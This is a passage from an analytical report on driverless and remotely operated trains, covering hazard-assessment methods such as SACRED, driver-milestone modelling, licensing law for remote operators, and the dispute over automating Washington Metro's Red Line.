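where n is how often someone is in a train's path and p is the share of cases in which the train stops or the person gets away in time. Suppose this happens 20 times a year and that a driver prevents 30% of the collisions. That leaves 14. If the automation prevents only 10%, 18 people are hit. But if better fencing cuts the number of people in a train's path from 20 to 15, the figure falls to 13.5, slightly better than with the driver.

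These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would have to separate stations, crossings and open track. But they show that a railway can make up for poor obstacle detection if it keeps enough people off the track. Building the fence and keeping the driver would be safer still, so the comparison should include that option.

### The SACRED method

A single average value of p can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a camera system detects 990 out of 1,000 people, but the ten it misses are the only ones wearing dark clothes at night. Its average is 99%, yet it fails every time in that situation. Hunter and colleagues developed SACRED (Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital space) largely because purely statistical measures of machine learning can overlook such cases.

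They designed the method for trains that do not exist yet, and their example is a hypothetical GoA4 light-rail system in Berlin with cameras at the front. Applied to a person on the track, its seven steps might go as follows:

1. Concept assurance: engineers describe the route and choose a critical situation, such as a train entering a crowded station.
2. Hazard identification: they list physical hazards, such as a passenger falling from the platform, and digital ones, such as software that does not register the passenger.
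3. Requirements capture: they ask drivers how they spot the danger and what they do, and read reports of past incidents.
4. Hazard classification: they rank the hazards again using what the drivers told them. If a new hazard has come up, they return to step 2.
5. Failure management: they decide what happens if the system misses the person, including how anyone would find out.
6. Design assurance: they compare what the train needs with what existing cameras and software can do.
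7. Safe operating concept: they set the limits within which the train may run, such as a top speed or a minimum visibility.

Step 3 is especially valuable because engineers who never asked drivers about their judgements would not know to replace them. For example, a driver may slow down because somebody is standing oddly close to the edge, well before there is an obstacle to detect. Step 6 can end a project before the railway buys any trains. The Dutch stereo camera reliably detected people only up to 50 metres away, so a plan that needed 500 metres would fail at this step.

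However, SACRED does not specify what level of safety is acceptable. Hunter and colleagues also leave the details of each step and the division into physical and digital hazards to later work. SACRED helps organise the search for hazards, but a railway would still have to meet the common safety method or its local equivalent.

### What drivers can teach the software

The University of York team tried out part of SACRED in a later study, with the cooperation of ASLEF, the British train drivers' union, and support from Siemens Mobility. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, 2025) starts from the way drivers learn a route. A milestone is a point where the driving task changes. For example, when the edge of a platform comes into view, the driver stops cruising and starts to approach the station.

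The researchers tested whether this context helps software to predict the next setting of the power and brake controls. Their model chooses the setting I that maximises

P(I) × ∏ P(o | I)^w

P(I) is how often the setting occurs, and P(o | I) is how likely an observation o (such as speed, acceleration or the signal's limit) is with that setting. The weight w depends on the current driving task. During cruising, the speed limit has a weight of 150% and acceleration has a weight of 10%. When the train has to slow down, the weight for acceleration rises to 150%. A railway professional who knew the route helped set the weights.

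The study used 25 simulator runs on a route from Swalwell Junction to Newcastle. Weighting the observations improved accuracy by about 5% in most driving tasks compared with a model that treated them all equally. During cruising, accuracy rose from 65–75% to about 80%, and to about 90% when the model was also given the previous control settings.

This is a modest result. The team tuned the weights on the same route, so the gain might shrink elsewhere, and correctly predicting a control setting does not guarantee safe driving. In the simulator, the software always had the train's position, but the researchers have not yet worked out how to detect that a real train has passed a milestone. They also struggled to reproduce the model's memory of earlier settings outside the simulator.

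The study also includes a quick check with real pictures. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, or 220 to 440 metres at 125 mph (about 200 km/h). Software trained on a public set of railway pictures failed to detect green signals from 400 metres. That set was intended mostly for finding obstacles and track at closer range, so different training might help. According to the milestones paper, Europe's railway standards set out no concrete way to approve machine learning for train control, so even software that passed such a check would not be certain to enter service.

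The study shows that a union and a train builder can work together on safety evidence even if they disagree about jobs. ASLEF's cooperation does not mean it supports driverless trains, and the paper does not describe what the union contributed.

### Evidence about people

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-level technology readiness scale. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, published a matching human readiness scale for rating how well a system suits its users. At level 6, representative users have tried a mature design in a realistic simulator or the real setting. At level 7, they have tested it with the actual hardware and software in the place where they will work. Level 9 requires successful service with continued monitoring of people's performance.

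The two ratings can differ widely. Funke and colleagues report that remote driving of trams at the Holtet depot in Oslo reached technology level 7. Staff woke trams remotely, took control and drove them, and every test protocol was completed successfully. The project also measured usability and reaction times, but their report gives no figures for either, so it provides little evidence about human readiness.

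The Dutch main-line trial used real equipment and qualified drivers, which would fit human level 7. But each operator drove for only one day, and nobody tested a night shift or a rare emergency. A level of 5 or 6 seems fairer for the complete job, even if the cameras and radio link could be rated higher.

A railway should use the lower of the two levels to decide when the safety driver can leave. It could raise the human level fairly cheaply by running full shifts in a simulator with unexpected faults.

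### From the depot to the main line

Funke and colleagues propose introducing remote operation gradually, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. Each stage includes most of the functions of the earlier ones.

| Stage | Main additions |
|---|---|
| Train standing in a depot | Wake the train, run its self-tests, read its faults and shut it down |
| Train moving in a depot | Drive, brake, sound the horn, watch the track and couple trains |
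| Empty train to its first platform | Take and release control, choose ETCS modes and handle emergency radio calls |
| Empty train on the main line | Hand over to and from the automation, and keep the doors closed |
| Freight train on the main line | The same handovers, with a warning to people nearby before departure |
| Passenger train on the main line | Open and close the doors for passengers, and talk to them |

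The number of new functions a stage requires is a poor measure of the risk it adds. Leaving the depot for the first platform requires 29 new functions, the most of any stage. Carrying passengers requires hardly any, but it is by far the most dangerous stage.

The checks on who may take control and the monitoring of the remote operator's alertness also come too late, because they first appear at the third stage and trains already move at the second. Trains move slowly in a depot, but staff walk between them and climb aboard. Funke and colleagues offer their lists as an example for railways to adapt, and a railway would do well to move these two functions to the second stage.

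The safest order for introducing remote operation is not the most profitable one. Starting up a parked train remotely is the least risky stage, but somebody still has to travel to the train to drive it. For passenger railways, Funke and colleagues therefore put remote driving first and remote preparation second. A railway under pressure to save money may want to skip the stage where its operators could learn with the least risk.

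The proposal sets no pass mark for moving from one stage to the next. A railway and its safety authority could agree on one beforehand, such as a set number of movements without the safety driver intervening. Remote driving would fail any reasonable test for carrying passengers at the Dutch rate of two interventions in 92 runs.

### Who counts as the driver

The law in most countries was written when train drivers sat in the train. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007) defines a train driver as somebody able and authorised to drive trains "in an autonomous, responsible and safe manner". Drivers need a licence, which covers health, education and general skills, and certificates for the lines and types of train they drive.

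The definition does not require the driver to be in the cab, so a remote operator who controls the traction and brakes appears to need a licence. An operator who only watches automated trains and responds to their requests is harder to classify, because this person does not drive in the ordinary sense and the directive's category of other crew with safety tasks covers only staff on board.

CER, the association of Europe's railway companies, reads the directive more narrowly. Its *Train Drivers' Directive* (2026) treats the directive as applying only where a driver has to be in the cab. CER acknowledges that GoA4 raises the question of what qualifications control-centre staff need, but wants a "study-first approach" before the EU adopts any rules. Waiting would avoid fixing requirements for jobs that are still changing. It would also leave each railway to decide how to train the people who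 take over in an emergency.

The European Commission planned to propose a revision of the Train Drivers Directive in the second quarter of 2026 and turn it into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, according to Trackopedia's *EC plans regulation on Train Drivers Directive from 2026*. The proposal was still pending in mid-June, according to *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the certification of train drivers* (2026) by EIM, an association of infrastructure managers. Freight railways face a further obstacle, as Funke and colleagues point out. Europe's operating rules assume a driver on board, so unattended freight trains will need new rules for failures and emergencies.

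Other countries have different rules, as the table shows. Few of these rules mention remote operators, so the table's entries on remote operators rely partly on inference.

| Place | General rule | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU main lines | Licence and certificates under the directive | Probably needs a licence to drive, unclear for supervision |
| Germany | A 2011 ordinance applies the directive, and metros have separate rules | The same uncertainty on main lines |
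| Japan | National licence to drive, and a driver on board unless the line and trains are safe without one | Probably needs a licence to drive by hand |
| Australia | No national licence, but the railway must ensure that staff are competent | Rail safety worker, whether driving or controlling movements |
| United States, main lines | Federal certification for anyone who moves a locomotive | Needs certification to drive, as remote-control staff in freight yards already do |
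| United States, metros | No federal driver's licence | Depends on the transit agency and its safety regulator |

The directive also allows EU countries to exempt metros, trams and private freight lines. An employee could therefore supervise trains on a metro without the licence that the same work might require on a main line.

Australia's approach fits remote operation best, because it covers any work that can affect a train's movement, wherever the worker sits. Its weakness is that each railway largely judges the competence of its own staff. Driver licensing provides an outside check, but it does not test whether someone can judge distance on delayed video or diagnose a fault in a train they cannot see. A remote operator who drives should probably have both a licence and a separate certificate for remote operation.

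### Washington's case for automation

Train staffing has become a political dispute in Washington. On 23 April 2026 the board of the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the city's Metro, backed a plan to modernise the Red Line, which has 27 stations and is 51 kilometres long. WMATA's *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Program Vision and Red Line Modernization Project* (2026) sets aside $913 million for the next six years.

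WMATA blames some delays on operators who accelerate and brake inconsistently, and argues that it cannot easily prevent human error and trespassing with the current system. It also expects automation to allow more trains per hour at a lower operating cost.

*Improper Vehicle Movement events* (2026), from the safety regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), describes two events in March 2025 in which operators set off towards trains ahead without the speed commands that authorise movement. Both operators broke an operating rule and risked a collision. These events support WMATA's point about human error, but two cases do not show how often operators prevent accidents. Equipment also fails, as it did in the 2009 collision near Fort Totten.

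The figures on incidents involving people near the tracks support platform doors more than driverless trains. WMATA's *Rail Modernization Update* (2026) lists 24 deaths, 21 injuries and 330 trespasses between the start of 2024 and July 2026. Every train had an operator, so operators cannot prevent every such death. But WMATA notes that platform doors have benefits of their own, and it could install them and keep its operators. The planned doors are about 1.7 metres high, so they would stop falls but not everyone determined to climb over.

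WMATA's *Rail Modernization Program* (2026) lists 165 signalling control rooms with more than 28,000 relays. Replacing them should reduce failures and the time maintenance staff spend beside the track, whether or not anyone sits in the cab.

WMATA also asked railways with experience of automation to review its plans. The panel, from Honolulu, Copenhagen, London and Madrid, supported the aim of GoA4. Vance Tsuda, a panel member and the project director in Honolulu, told the Associated Press that the city's driverless line had had no crashes or injuries associated with automation. He argued that a person might miss an open door and let the train leave: "If you have somebody making that decision, they could make a wrong decision."

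Honolulu's line had been open for only about three years. Even with no accidents in that time, the true rate could be as high as one a year, at 95% confidence. The line's record is encouraging, but the much longer records of older driverless metros are better evidence.

### The unions' case

Metro's largest union, ATU Local 689, argues in *Union Critical of WMATA Plan to Ignore State of Good Repair* that before moving to full automation, WMATA should deal with more than $15 billion of overdue and expected repairs and with trains that overrun stations. It also wants to keep people "at the forefront and in the cab", because staff acted bravely in past disasters. Benjamin Lynn, a spokesman for the union, which represents about 8,500 WMATA employees, told WTOP in *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) that it does not oppose progress but considers this step premature.

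The argument about repairs is partly right. The review panel also told WMATA to check whether existing equipment, including the railcars, is reliable enough for GoA4. A fault that an operator can fix in two minutes may strand a train with no staff on board. But the old signalling needs replacing too, so some of the automation money would also pay for repairs.

National unions use stronger language. John Costa, president of the Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), called an earlier $5.65 billion version of the plan "dangerous, expensive, and reckless". The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 38 unions, describes operators as first responders in *Transportation Labor Opposes WMATA's Automation Scheme*. It also cites a 2022 study that found operators essential for safety, but does not name the study, so readers cannot check it.

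John Samuelsen of the Transport Workers Union told the Associated Press in the same story that automation was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". He said passengers would have to evacuate themselves, which would be "a disaster in a system which runs on a third rail". The two Vancouver stoppages of 2014 showed that this danger is real. Nobody was hurt in them, so they don't support the word "catastrophe", but an operator on each train could have kept passengers informed and might have driven them to a station.

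The unions are also defending their members' jobs, and WMATA is trying to reduce its costs, but neither interest makes an argument wrong. A compromise would be to keep trained staff on the trains but out of the cab, as London's Docklands Light Railway does. This would address most of the concern about emergencies, but would save much less money than removing them.

### Los Angeles

Los Angeles has had less of this conflict so far. In January 2026 its transit board unanimously chose an automated underground line through the Santa Monica Mountains. Speakers from labour, business and a university supported the choice at the meeting, according to Streetsblog's *January 2026 Los Angeles Metro Board Round-Up* (2026). The main alternative was a monorail, so their support does not show what they think of removing operators.

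A new line has no operators who could lose their jobs, which probably makes agreement easier. It can also be built with platform doors and evacuation routes, whereas Washington has to add doors to existing stations and get approval from historic preservation bodies.

The Los Angeles plan also illustrates the argument about capacity. Trains would run every 2.5 minutes at peak times, according to the Office of Supervisor Lindsey Horvath's *Supervisor Horvath and Metro Board Advance Decades-in-the-Making Sepulveda Transit Corridor Project*, and would be shorter than usual. If a round trip took an hour, the line would need 24 trains instead of the 12 it would need at five-minute intervals. If each train had a driver, the line would need twice as many drivers to provide the same number of seats. When trains are driverless, running short trains frequently costs little more in staff than running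 long ones less often.

### What the regulator will need

WMSC has not endorsed either side. In December 2024 it agreed to the return of automatic operation on the Red Line, with operators in the cab. WMSC's *ATO Operation, Train Operations, and Station Berthing* (2025) records that an inspector made an unannounced visit to Union Station the following month to check where 21 trains stopped. WMSC later raised problems with automated trains overrunning stations. A spokesperson told FOX 5, in *WMATA to vote on budget plan that includes Red Line automation* (2026), that the next level of automation would have to complete WMATA's safety certification process before carrying passengers.

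Much of the evidence for that process does not exist yet. WMATA expects to appoint an independent safety assessor in the summer of 2027 and to finish its description of how the automated railway will operate in November 2027. That description should state who will go to a stopped train, from where and how quickly. Until WMATA publishes those details, no one can properly test its promise that workers will respond to emergencies or the unions' warning that passengers will be left alone.
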